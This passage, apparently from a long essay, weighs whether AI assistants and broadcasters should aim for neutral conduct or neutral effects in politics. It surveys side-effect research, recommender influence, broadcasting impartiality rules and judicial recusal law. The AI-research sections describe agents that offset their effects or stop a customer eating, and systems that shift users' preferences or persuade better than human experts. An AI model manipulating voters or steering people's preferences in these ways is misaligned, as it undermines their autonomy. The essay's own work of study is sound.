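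The gap of 60 depends on the assumption that profiles win no votes from people who already know the candidate. If each profile also persuades 5% of the people who have heard of its candidate, A gains another 45 votes and B another 15. The totals become 55 and 85, which halves the gap. To equalise the effects, an assistant would therefore need to know how voters respond to profiles of candidates they already know, as well as which candidates they have heard of.

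### Baselines in research on side effects

AI safety researchers encountered the problem of baselines when they tried to stop agents from causing incidental damage. A robot whose only reward is for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty, so that the agent receives

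reward − β d(s; s′)

at each step. Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the first departs from the second, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tested three baselines on simple agents in small grid worlds.

One baseline for measuring an agent's effects is the starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent incurs a penalty for something it did not do. Under two of the three measures of deviation, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. An assistant with this baseline would try to keep each candidate's support where it stood in the first poll of an election, and would work against the candidates' own campaigning.

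The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. Using it removes the reason to interfere with the customer's meal but creates another bad incentive. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it fell off and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, rescuing it counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

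Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting and treat it as a fault. Yet an outcome-neutral agent is supposed to offset its effect when it has helped one side. If an assistant answered a voter's question about B's housing policy and the voter became more interested in B, the assistant would have a reason to reduce that interest, perhaps by volunteering a criticism of him.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs the penalty for an action once, so it gains nothing by reversing the action later. To catch delayed harm, Krakovna and colleagues project forward from both the action and the inaction, assuming the agent does nothing more. With suitable measures of deviation, agents using this baseline avoided interference and offsetting in their tests.

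This still depends on what counts as doing nothing. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment, so an agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A related problem arises when an assistant has already misstated B's record. The error is now part of the assistant's starting point, so comparing its actions with doing nothing gives it no reason to correct the error.

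The measure of deviation matters too. A measure that records only whether the agent can still return to the baseline penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how many possible future states the agent has put out of reach.

Low impact and outcome neutrality are different goals. If an assistant brings each candidate 100,000 new votes, its impact is large but equal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the baseline in side-effects research is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. The paper also describes a proposal by Kosoy (2021) to use the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as a baseline. For a voter's question, the equivalent might be a referral to a librarian, which is closer than silence to what voters would do without an assistant.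 Researchers have tried few of these ideas in training assistants. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly been about evaluation, for example with simulated tools that let a risky action play out harmlessly.

### AI systems that change people's preferences

Breaking a vase does not change anyone's opinion of vases, but an answer about a candidate may change what a voter wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step so that it includes a person's changing state of mind, θ. They define influence against an inaction policy, π_noop. A policy π influences the person if

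P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

which means that over H steps the person's views are likely to develop differently with the system than without it.

One of their examples is a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but the theories would make him a believer, and he would then rate each further one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will show him the theories if it has three or more steps to recover the initial loss. Judging every step by his initial preferences would protect him in this case, but if he were already a believer, the system would work to keep him one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that systems which align users strongly to their past preferences become misaligned as the environment changes.

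Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. The objective closest to outcome neutrality requires people's views to develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. In most of the examples, only doing nothing meets this requirement. Another objective permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Doing nothing always meets this condition and is often the only policy that does. These problems arise even though the analysis assumes that the system already knows how people's preferences change.

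Outcome neutrality between candidates is less strict than a ban on influence. An assistant that converts one voter to A and another to B influences both people but leaves the race unchanged. Someone who worries about manipulation should therefore not be satisfied that the effects cancel out.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat influence as unavoidable and propose limits on it rather than a guarantee of neutrality. One limit restricts how far a system may set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term values. Another restricts how much the person would object afterwards to the course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with. Bob the believer would not object at all, so the second limit offers little protection alone. Kanwal and Tran combine it with others, including bounds on manipulation.

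### Predicting and steering voters

An agent that aims at equal effects has to know r_A and r_B. For an election, it must estimate what users already know, how they will react to each profile and what they would have done without the assistant. These estimates go out of date during a campaign, so the agent has to keep monitoring voters and adjusting what it tells them. It is then choosing its words for their effect on the vote. The steering objection to outcome neutrality is that an agent can pursue equal effects only by managing people's choices.

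Existing methods show how much the agent would need to know. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) presents a way to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and to penalise it for departing from shifts the designers consider safe. Penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones. However, the method requires a model of how users choose, and researchers can check only whether that model predicts behaviour, because there is no ground truth for human preferences.

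A more ambitious proposal comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their agent would steer the world towards states in which people have more power, with extra weight for those who have little. They measure power by how many possible goals a person can attain, on a logarithmic scale, and combine individuals' power I_h into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

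where ξ > 0 controls the aversion to inequality. Suppose one person can choose between two goals and another between eight, which gives them 1 and 3 units of power. With ξ = 1, P is about 0.68. If both could choose between four goals, they would have 2 units each and P would rise to 1. The agent doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants, but it does need a model of how people with given goals behave, and it has to treat the strong and the weak differently. Heitzig and Potham argue that such an agent would have good incentives, such as following orders and accepting correction. It would still be an agent whose task is to redistribute power.

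The knowledge needed to produce equal results can also be used to produce unequal ones. Whoever controls an assistant that can keep an election race tied could have it aim for a ten-point lead instead. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for personalisation, acknowledges that a model with detailed knowledge of a user's values and vulnerabilities could tailor manipulation to that person. AI systems are already persuasive enough for this to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with expert human persuaders who had strong incentives to win.

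An assistant can follow a rule such as "describe both candidates' records by the same standard" if it knows the request and the records, even if it doesn't know the state of the race. Its answers will still affect votes. The people who write the rule may consult forecasts when choosing it. But the public can read and dispute a rule, while nobody can easily inspect millions of separate decisions about what each voter should hear.

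*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a third approach, which removes the agent's incentive to influence certain things without requiring those things to stay the same. The paper applies it to "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs, which are open to deliberate manipulation and for which designers cannot easily specify a good outcome. The training method counts only the rewards that the agent could obtain without changing the delicate part.

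In one illustration, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects a reward of 10. A modified agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long way round for a reward of 1. This resembles what philosophers call neutrality of aim, but it does not guarantee neutral effects. In a simulation of content recommendation, users' preferences drifted less under the modified training, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

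### Harm from rules that ignore effects

Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive is safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may meet this condition because many different sources influence them. This hypothesis becomes less plausible if most voters consult the same assistant.

In other settings the condition clearly fails. Suppose two communities are in violent conflict, and an assistant helps members of either one list the home addresses of activists on the other side. The assistant passes the swap test. But if only one community has armed gangs, the assistant is foreseeably helping those gangs find their victims, and a policy that ignores effects gives it no reason to stop.

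Defenders of rules can answer that the assistant should not compile such lists for anyone. That rule is just as even-handed and prevents the harm, much as a ban on assault protects the weaker child. But the people who chose this rule had to consider effects to do so, and they could write it only because they anticipated the danger.

A similar disagreement exists about AI safety in general. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues for absolute prohibitions because people may not know an advanced system's goals, even if they know it will pursue them effectively. The system is then safer if there are some means it will never use. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, is less confident that moral rules make systems safe. He argues that an advanced system need not be especially safe just because it follows a standard version of deontology, the family of moral theories on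 which some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences. When moral rules and safety conflict, he would favour safety.

For political neutrality, the two positions suggest that the assistant would follow a rule of conduct, while its developers and outside researchers would study the rule's effects and revise it when it does harm. This makes sense because a ban on steering voters addresses one danger but leaves others that no rule yet covers. The assistant would not aim for equal effects, but they would still be worth measuring.

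### One policy across many conversations

An assistant's effects grow with the number of people who use it, even if its policy is perfectly even-handed. If a million undecided voters had the same gaps in their knowledge as the 1,000 in the example, equal profiles would bring A 10,000 votes and B 70,000. That 60,000-vote difference could decide an election, even though the assistant would have behaved the same way as it did with 1,000 voters.

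Scale also magnifies small failures of even treatment. Suppose an assistant's wording makes each of a million users 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote for A. Hardly anyone would notice this in a single answer, but it would give A 2,000 extra votes. Suppose instead that a million volunteers each talk to one voter. Each volunteer is equally likely to favour A or B, and shifts the listener 5 percentage points towards that candidate. The volunteers' biases are 25 times as strong, but they mostly cancel, and the net effect is typically about 50 votes. The effect of a shared bias grows in proportion to the number of conversations, while the typical effect of independent biases grows only with its square root.

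*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes the same point about forecasting. If many decision-makers consult the same three to five major models, their errors are no longer independent and they accumulate. This argument holds only if the models have systematic biases, different models share those biases, and people absorb them.

Some evidence suggests that models share biases. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), most pairs of models leaned the same way across topics, and models from the same family agreed more strongly. Voters who switch between assistants may therefore get less variety than they expect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines AI agents in financial markets and measures how correlated their actions remain after accounting for each agent's response to observable conditions. Adding agents does not average out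 this shared component. It is not yet known whether the pattern holds in other domains.

It is harder to establish whether people absorb the bias, since a voter may ignore an answer or hear the opposite from a friend. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts they saw shifted the emotions they expressed. This shows that a single policy can affect a large population, though expressing an emotion is very different from changing a vote.

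Effects can also build up within one person's use of an assistant. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. A voter who finds an answer about A's tax plan interesting may ask three more questions about A and none about B. Each answer could pass the swap test, yet the voter would learn much more about A. This feedback does not always escalate, but it can go badly even when the user and the system both pursue reasonable goals. Testers who treat every request as independent will miss it.

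## What broadcasting rules require

Many democracies regulate the neutrality of broadcasters, which reach millions of people with one editorial policy. In Britain, Parliament sets requirements in the Communications Act 2003, the regulator Ofcom turns them into its Broadcasting Code, and the BBC adds its own Editorial Guidelines. The explanatory notes to the *Communications Act 2003* (2003) give the purpose as keeping services "free from undue bias", which could refer to conduct or to effects, but the detailed clauses mostly concern conduct.

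### Conduct, effect and perception in the British rules

Section 319 of the Act, which Ofcom's *Appendix 1* (2017) reproduces, requires Ofcom to set standards so that broadcasters present news with due impartiality. Section 320 adds requirements for matters of political or industrial controversy and current public policy. A channel's provider must keep its own opinions on these matters off the air, which is abstention. On television and national radio, it must also preserve due impartiality, which is a form of even treatment. Local radio stations instead have the lighter duty of not giving undue prominence to the views of particular people or bodies across their programmes as a whole.

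Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) apply the duty to abstain to the licence holder, its officers and people with editorial responsibility, but not to ordinary presenters. Under Rule 5.9 of the Code, the host of a discussion show may argue for higher taxes every night, as long as the channel adequately represents other views and the host doesn't exploit regular appearances in a way that compromises due impartiality. Reading out opposing views only so the host can dismiss them isn't enough.

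A few rules concern whether programmes appear impartial to audiences. Rule 5.3 bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes, unless there is an exceptional editorial justification. The rule would exclude an MP even if she read the bulletin fairly. Ofcom's reason is that audiences see politicians as having an interest in promoting a partial view, and it wants viewers to perceive the news as impartial. Rule 5.8, which requires presenters to disclose personal interests that call a programme's impartiality into question, has a similar purpose.

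Judges and regulators discuss effects mainly when they explain why the rules exist. Ofcom's *Sanction* decision against the channel GB News quotes a court that described the aim as a level playing field for competing views. It also quotes Lord Bingham, who hoped that in open debate "the good will over time drive out the bad". He wanted views to compete on fair terms and expected some of them to lose, so even the purpose of the rules is not outcome neutrality.

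The guidance on scheduling shows that the rules demand little in terms of effects. A channel can balance one programme with another, but a 3 a.m. reply to an 8 p.m. programme will almost never be enough, because the same viewers must have a realistic chance to watch both. But Ofcom does not expect the channel to predict who will watch or to win a similar audience for the reply. If 500,000 people watch the first programme and 200,000 watch a reply at the same hour the next evening, the channel may well have complied. To be neutral in outcome, it would have to repeat the reply or make it more persuasive.

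| Clause | What it requires | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Section 320(1)(a), Rule 5.4 | The provider keeps its own opinions off the air | Conduct (abstention) |
| Section 320(1)(b), Rules 5.5 and 5.11 | The provider preserves due impartiality | Conduct (even treatment) |
| Rule 5.12 | On major matters, the provider includes a wide range of significant views and gives them due weight | Conduct (even treatment) |
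| Rule 5.3 | Politicians do not present news programmes | Perception |
| Rule 5.8 | Presenters disclose relevant personal interests | Perception |
| Section 319(2)(l) | Broadcasters do not influence people's minds without their knowledge | Effect on viewers, but not equal effects on the sides |

### What "due" adds

How much impartiality is due depends on the programme's subject and nature, the type of channel, what the audience probably expects and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. A historical drama needs less than a serious documentary about a current controversy. Broadcasters do not have to divide time equally or represent every argument.

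There are good reasons not to require equal time. Ten minutes of answering hostile questions help a minister less than ten minutes of uninterrupted speech. An equal-time rule also doesn't settle how many sides there are. In an hour-long programme, two sides would get 30 minutes each and ten sides would get six, and anyone who can split one position into two increases its total share.

The guidance therefore leaves the method to editors, who can invite opponents, summarise their case, quote their public statements or have the interviewer put their arguments. Editors cannot meet the duty just by inviting someone who declines, and they must not assume that viewers already know the other side. On major matters, Rules 5.11 and 5.12 require the range of views to appear in the same programme or in "clearly linked and timely" programmes.

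Due weight means unequal coverage when the evidence strongly favours one side. Ofcom does not always require an opposing view if that view contradicts established fact, and it treats the scientific principles behind man-made global warming as broadly settled. To decide whether an issue is settled, broadcasters should consider whether science has established it and whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions challenge it. The reference to parties is a weakness, because if a large party denied a well-supported finding, broadcasters would have a reason to treat it as controversial even though the evidence had not changed.

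When a regulator treats a question as settled, the impartiality rules don't require a channel to include a denial, but they don't stop it from broadcasting one either. In 2007 Channel 4 showed *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that attacked climate science. Ofcom regarded the science as settled, so it held that the impartiality rules did not apply to the film's treatment of the science. It found a breach of those rules only in the part about policy towards developing countries. Any limit on broadcasting such denials has to come from other rules, on accuracy in news and on materially misleading the audience.

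The BBC's definition is close to Ofcom's. *Section 2* of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, which covers impartiality, adds the aim that audiences should know that no personal or other agenda influences what the BBC broadcasts. The BBC's *Guidance* on the subject describes the guidelines as more demanding than Ofcom's Code. The current edition of the guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025 and puts impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

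*From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel* (2007), a review for the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, argued that editors should picture balance as a wheel with many spokes rather than a seesaw with left and right at its ends, because many disputes have more than two sides. This is an improvement, but it requires editors to judge how many sides a dispute has.

In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage. He thought it was generally good but found that the BBC sometimes gave too much attention to marginal opinions on subjects such as climate change because its idea of impartiality was too rigid. He joked about a debate in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter settles on about four and a half. An earlier edition of the BBC guidelines already allowed minority views to receive less weight than the prevailing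 consensus, but included a warning that leaving out an important perspective might damage perceptions of the BBC's impartiality.

An editor who gives a finding due weight is still following policy neutrality if they would have given it the same prominence had it embarrassed the other side. Researchers have used experiments to study whether false balance misleads audiences, which is a question about effects.

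### Coverage in proportion to support

Election coverage follows additional rules in Section Six of the Code. Broadcasters must give due weight to parties and independent candidates, taking into account evidence of their past electoral support, current support or both. They must also consider appropriate coverage for parties and candidates with significant views and perspectives. Ofcom sets no formula for weighing these factors.

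Suppose that at the last election party A won 50% of the vote, B 40% and C 10%. A new party, N, now has 20% in the polls, while A has 42%, B 30% and C 8%. One million people intend to vote, and a broadcaster has 100 minutes of coverage to divide. Assume that each minute brings the party it covers 1,000 voters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

| How the broadcaster divides the time | Minutes for A | Minutes for B | Minutes for C | Minutes for N | N's share of the vote afterwards |
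|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By votes at the last election | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 18.2% |
| By the average of past votes and polls | 46 | 35 | 9 | 10 | 19.1% |
| By polls | 42 | 30 | 8 | 20 | 20.0% |
| Equally | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20.5% |

Coverage in proportion to the polls gives parties unequal minutes but leaves their vote shares unchanged, so it is outcome-neutral if the measure is vote share and the baseline is no coverage. Any weight on past elections moves the shares back towards their old balance. Under the average, N gains 10,000 voters, but its share falls by almost a percentage point. If a minute of coverage wins N twice as many voters as it wins an established party, N's share under the average falls only to 19.8%.

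A party with no past votes and no showing in the polls gets no coverage under any formula based on support. Its coverage then depends on editors deciding that it has a significant perspective, and they may be slow to notice one. Polls also partly reflect earlier coverage, so the formula can perpetuate an advantage that broadcasters helped to create.

The argument for the rule is that voters have more use for information about parties that might govern, and that equal time would entitle anyone who could pay an election deposit to as much coverage as the prime minister. This argument seems right about the total amount of coverage. It is a weaker reason to weight past votes once good polls are available, although polls can be wrong, whereas people actually cast those votes.

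If one candidate takes part in a report about a single constituency, the Code requires the broadcaster to invite the others with significant past or current support, but the report can go ahead if they refuse. On polling day, broadcasters must end discussion of election issues when voting begins and may not publish opinion polls until voting ends. These duties to abstain plainly reflect a worry that a late broadcast might change votes when nobody has time to answer it.

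### Equal time in the United States and speaking time in France

The Fairness Doctrine, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949, required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The second duty resembles due impartiality. The first meant that a station could not stay neutral on a local dispute by ignoring it, which the second alone would have allowed.

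The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), but the FCC abandoned it in 1987. The FCC had come to believe that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy, because each item could bring demands for a reply. It objected to the doctrine's effect on the amount of debate, rather than on how any side fared.

The equal-time rule, in section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, still requires a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime to offer equal opportunities to every other candidate for the same office. The rule governs the station's conduct regardless of how much support each candidate has, so a candidate with 1% in the polls has the same claim as the front-runner. In 1959 the FCC applied it to news film after a complaint by Lar Daly, a perennial fringe candidate in Chicago. Congress then exempted genuine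 newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and on-the-spot coverage of news events. Without these exemptions, a news interview with one of twelve candidates could have entitled the other eleven to airtime.

The dispute in 2026 was over which programmes count as news interviews. ABC argued that its talk show *The View* was exempt and opposed the FCC's efforts to reopen the question (WGAU, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, 2026). In an FCC filing, TechFreedom, the Authors Guild and others called the agency's action retaliation against disfavoured speech (MediaPost, *First Amendment Watchdogs Blast FCC Over 'The View' Investigation*, 2026). *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) examines the exemption in late-night television and talk radio. Both sides are arguing about conduct, specifically how ABC chooses guests and how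 the FCC chooses whom to investigate.

Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, reported that the show had booked fewer candidates since February. A programme that invites no candidates treats them all alike and owes none of them airtime. This is the easiest way to comply with a rule that applies only once a candidate has appeared, but it probably hurts challengers unknown to viewers the most.

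Outside election campaigns, the French regulator Arcom reserves about a third of politicians' speaking time for the government and the president, whose time counts only when he takes part in national political debate. Parties share the rest in proportion to their weight, which depends on election results, seats, polls and their contribution to public debate. In a presidential election, candidates first receive time according to their support and how actively they campaign, which tends to preserve the existing balance between them. During the official campaign, they receive strictly equal time regardless of that balance.

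Arcom, the French broadcasting regulator, counted politicians' speaking time but not that of other people who talk about politics on television. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders complained that the news channel CNews lacked pluralism, and Arcom declined to issue a formal notice. On 13 February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that Arcom must consider the views of all participants, including presenters, columnists and guests, and gave it six months to reconsider the complaint.

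In July 2024 Arcom replied with a new test. It would look for a manifest and lasting imbalance in the variety of subjects, speakers and viewpoints, without attaching a political label to each speaker. In the notation used earlier, the court enlarged g, the record of features on which the sides are compared. This makes the test harder to evade but less precise, because a socialist's speaking time can be measured, while people will disagree about whether a columnist's remarks on crime were right-wing. The test still assesses what the channel broadcasts, and neither the court nor Arcom asked how CNews changed its viewers' votes.

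### Disputes over GB News and the BBC

GB News, a British channel launched in 2021, has fought Ofcom in court over two kinds of programme. The first was *State of the Nation*, in which Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, presented breaking news within his own show. Ofcom found breaches in two editions, and GB News had the decisions overturned in February 2025. Stanley (2026) recalls in *A fine old mess* that Rees-Mogg read out official updates without significant comment, so the dispute was more about who read the news than about whether it was slanted. In its March 2025 guidance, Ofcom accepts that Rule 5.3 does not cover politicians who read the news in other types of programme. It must assess those cases in their whole context under the general rule on news.

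The second case began on 12 February 2024, when GB News broadcast *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*. Rishi Sunak answered a studio audience's questions about his government, with a general election expected within the year. Ofcom received more than 500 complaints and decided that he had a "mostly uncontested platform". It found breaches of Rules 5.11 and 5.12 and fined the channel £100,000. The maximum fine was £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue, whichever was greater.

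GB News made two main arguments to the regulator. It said that the public had supplied the challenge, since a polling company had chosen the audience from undecided voters and neither Sunak nor the channel knew the questions in advance. It also said that the programme was the first of a series and that the channel had good reason to expect the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, to appear within weeks. According to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026), the channel said that Labour put its participation on hold after Ofcom announced the investigation.

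On 4 December 2026 the High Court dismissed the challenge. Mrs Justice Collins Rice said that there had been "no plan B" and that GB News had failed to maintain "a duly impartial outcome", by which she meant what the channel had put on air. *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (The London Economic, 2026) quotes the court's summary, which refers to the lack of sufficient alternative views in that programme or any follow-up. The breach did not depend on an estimate of how many votes Sunak had gained. GB News had argued in part that it had aimed for balance, but the rules required it to broadcast balance. The channel said that it was considering an appeal and would bring the format back in 2027, since both Ofcom and the court accepted that the format could comply in principle.

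Other critics think that Ofcom is too lenient. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, describes a parliamentary hearing at which an MP raised this criticism with Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire. He replied by encouraging two of Ofcom's critics to set up a left-wing version of GB News. This would be balance across the market. Two partisan channels with equal audiences might roughly cancel each other out, which could satisfy someone who cared only about effects.

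The Act doesn't allow that solution, because it places the duty on each provider. The Russian state broadcaster RT made a related argument about its own schedule. According to the law firm Wiggin, RT told the Court of Appeal that Ofcom should have considered other programmes it had shown over the same period, even though RT had not explicitly linked them and a viewer of one might never see the others. The court rejected the argument and upheld Ofcom's decisions.

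Pressure for stricter enforcement grew in late 2026. For *GB News seems to have become Reform TV*, Rusbridger (2026) assembled 20 journalists to check 15 hours of the channel's output against the rules, which is a test of conduct. *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that ministers were "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters. In November a judge let the campaign group Good Law Project challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate the channel TalkTV. One of the grounds in Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) is that presenters repeatedly expressed the same views. That complaint is about conduct over time, which a check of any single programme could miss.

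The BBC's crisis of November 2025 concerned accuracy as much as balance. A week before the 2024 US election, its programme *Panorama* had joined two passages, spoken more than 50 minutes apart, from Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021. The edit made it appear that he had told supporters he would walk with them to the Capitol and fight. The *Daily Telegraph* later published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards. The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, then resigned, and the BBC apologised for the edit. The memo also alleged bias in other coverage, including that of Gaza and transgender issues. These were complaints about conduct, and confirming or refuting most of them would require comparing many programmes.

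The crisis came just before the government opened its review of the BBC's Royal Charter, which expires at the end of 2027. The government updated its separate agreement with the BBC in December 2025. Ofcom must now write standards for the BBC's online material that include the special impartiality requirements, as Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* explains.

Trump sued the BBC for defamation. The BBC argued, among other things, that the programme had not harmed him, because voters re-elected him days later. That argument may help against a claim for damages, but it would not be a defence under Rule 5.7, which forbids broadcasters to misrepresent views and facts whether or not this changes anyone's vote.

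## What the law of judicial recusal requires

When a judge recuses themselves, a person whose job is to decide is abstaining, and somebody still has to settle the dispute. The effects of recusal therefore depend on who, if anyone, decides instead. This differs from a channel's owner keeping an opinion off the air, because the programme goes ahead without it.

People expect a judge to treat both parties evenly, which means that if the parties' facts and arguments were swapped, the ruling would be too. Helping both parties equally wouldn't achieve this. If a contract entitles a builder to £10,000 and his customer refuses to pay, it would be wrong to award him £5,000. Nobody can run this swap test on a judge, because a real case has only one set of facts. Recusal rules therefore rely on signs that a judge might fail the test, such as owning shares in one of the parties.

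### The American statute

The main American rule is section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Disqualification of justice, judge, or magistrate judge*. Under its general test, a federal judge must withdraw from any proceeding in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The section also specifically requires him to withdraw if he has a personal bias for or against a party, has personal knowledge of disputed facts, worked on the matter as a lawyer, or gave an opinion on its merits in an earlier government job. He must also withdraw if he, his spouse or a child living at home has a financial interest in a party, or if a close relative is a party or a lawyer in the case.

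The financial ground covers any ownership stake in a party, however small. This rule is easy to check but a poor guide to how tempted a judge would be. A judge with one $50 share in an oil company can't hear a case against it, even if the case could not affect the share price. A judge with $500,000 in the company's main rival faces a vaguer test and must withdraw only if the outcome could substantially affect that interest.

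Under *28 U.S.C. § 455*, as reproduced by FindLaw, a judge who discovers a financial interest in a party after spending substantial time on a case may sell the interest and continue, unless the outcome could have substantially affected its value. The parties can waive an objection based only on the general test, but not one based on the specific grounds.

### Opinions formed in court

Sometimes a judge comes to dislike a party during the case itself. *Liteky v. United States* (1994) involved three defendants tried in 1991 for damaging property at an army base. One of them, a priest named Roy Bourgeois, had been tried before the same judge in 1983, and the defendants asked the judge to step down because of how he had behaved at that earlier trial. They asked again after he admonished Bourgeois's lawyer and co-defendants in front of the jury. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the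 judge could stay on the case.

Justice Scalia reasoned that "bias" means a wrongful or inappropriate disposition. A judge who thinks badly of a defendant after hearing the evidence against him is not biased in this sense. Rulings alone almost never justify recusal, and opinions formed from events in court justify it only if they show favouritism or antagonism so deep that fair judgment would be impossible. Four justices agreed with the result but thought this standard for opinions too strict.

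Suppose a judge rejects 40 of the defence's 50 motions and grants 40 of the prosecution's 50. Under *Liteky*, the tally is not enough to disqualify the judge, since the defence may have filed worse motions. The defence's remedy is to appeal against the rulings it thinks wrong. American law therefore almost never lets a party prove partiality just by showing that a judge's decisions helped the other side more, which is what a test of outcome neutrality would measure.

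### Campaign money and the probability of bias

In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against A. T. Massey, a coal company that had driven him into bankruptcy by cancelling a contract. With an appeal likely, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, backed Brent Benjamin in the 2004 election for the state's highest court. Justia's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* recounts that he gave Benjamin's campaign committee the legal maximum of $1,000. He also gave almost $2.5 million to a political organisation that supported Benjamin and spent about $500,000 more himself. The total, roughly $3 million, was 6% of the verdict and more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined.

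Benjamin won the election, refused to withdraw from the case and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. Before a rehearing, two of his colleagues stepped aside, one from each side of the first vote. According to CCBJ's *Supreme Court Watch*, Benjamin, as acting chief justice, chose the judges who replaced them. The court then threw out the verdict again, 3–2.

In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the constitutional guarantee of due process had required Benjamin to withdraw. As FIRE's *Caperton v. Massey* explains, Justice Kennedy's majority opinion held that the probability of actual bias was too high for the Constitution to tolerate, without finding that Benjamin was in fact biased. Kennedy judged this partly from how much Blankenship had spent compared with everyone else and from the spending's apparent effect on the election. He considered what the money had done for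 Benjamin, not whether Benjamin's vote had deprived Caperton of a verdict he deserved.

Caperton won only a new hearing without Benjamin. In November 2009 the West Virginia court held that hearing and again ruled for Massey, this time 4–1. The recusal still achieved something, because Caperton finally received a decision from a court that did not include a judge the other side had helped to elect.

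Chief Justice Roberts dissented. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *As Urged by CAC, Supreme Court Adheres to the Text & History* quotes his warning that claims based on an "amorphous" probability of bias would themselves bring the courts into undeserved disrepute. He was right that the test is vague, because $3 million is clearly too much but nobody can say whether $30,000 would be. But the general test in section 455 is no more precise, and federal judges have applied it since 1974.

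### The fair-minded observer in Britain

British courts reached a similar test in *Porter v Magill* (2001). Shirley Porter, the leader of Westminster City Council, had promoted the sale of council homes in marginal wards, hoping the buyers would vote Conservative. Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* puts the cost of the discounts at £31 million, which an auditor said Porter should repay. She argued that the auditor had shown apparent bias by holding a press conference during his investigation. Lord Hope asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would see a real possibility of bias. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the observer would not.

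This imaginary observer is better informed than most of the public and, according to New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. The article summarises *Helow*, in which a Palestinian asylum seeker objected to a judge, Lady Cosgrove, because she belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose magazine had published views hostile to the Palestine Liberation Organisation. The House of Lords rejected the objection because nothing suggested that she shared those views.

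The reasonable-observer test lets courts protect the appearance of fairness without surveying the public. Its weakness is that judges decide what a reasonable person would think of judges, and actual public confidence in the courts may be quite different from what those judges assume.

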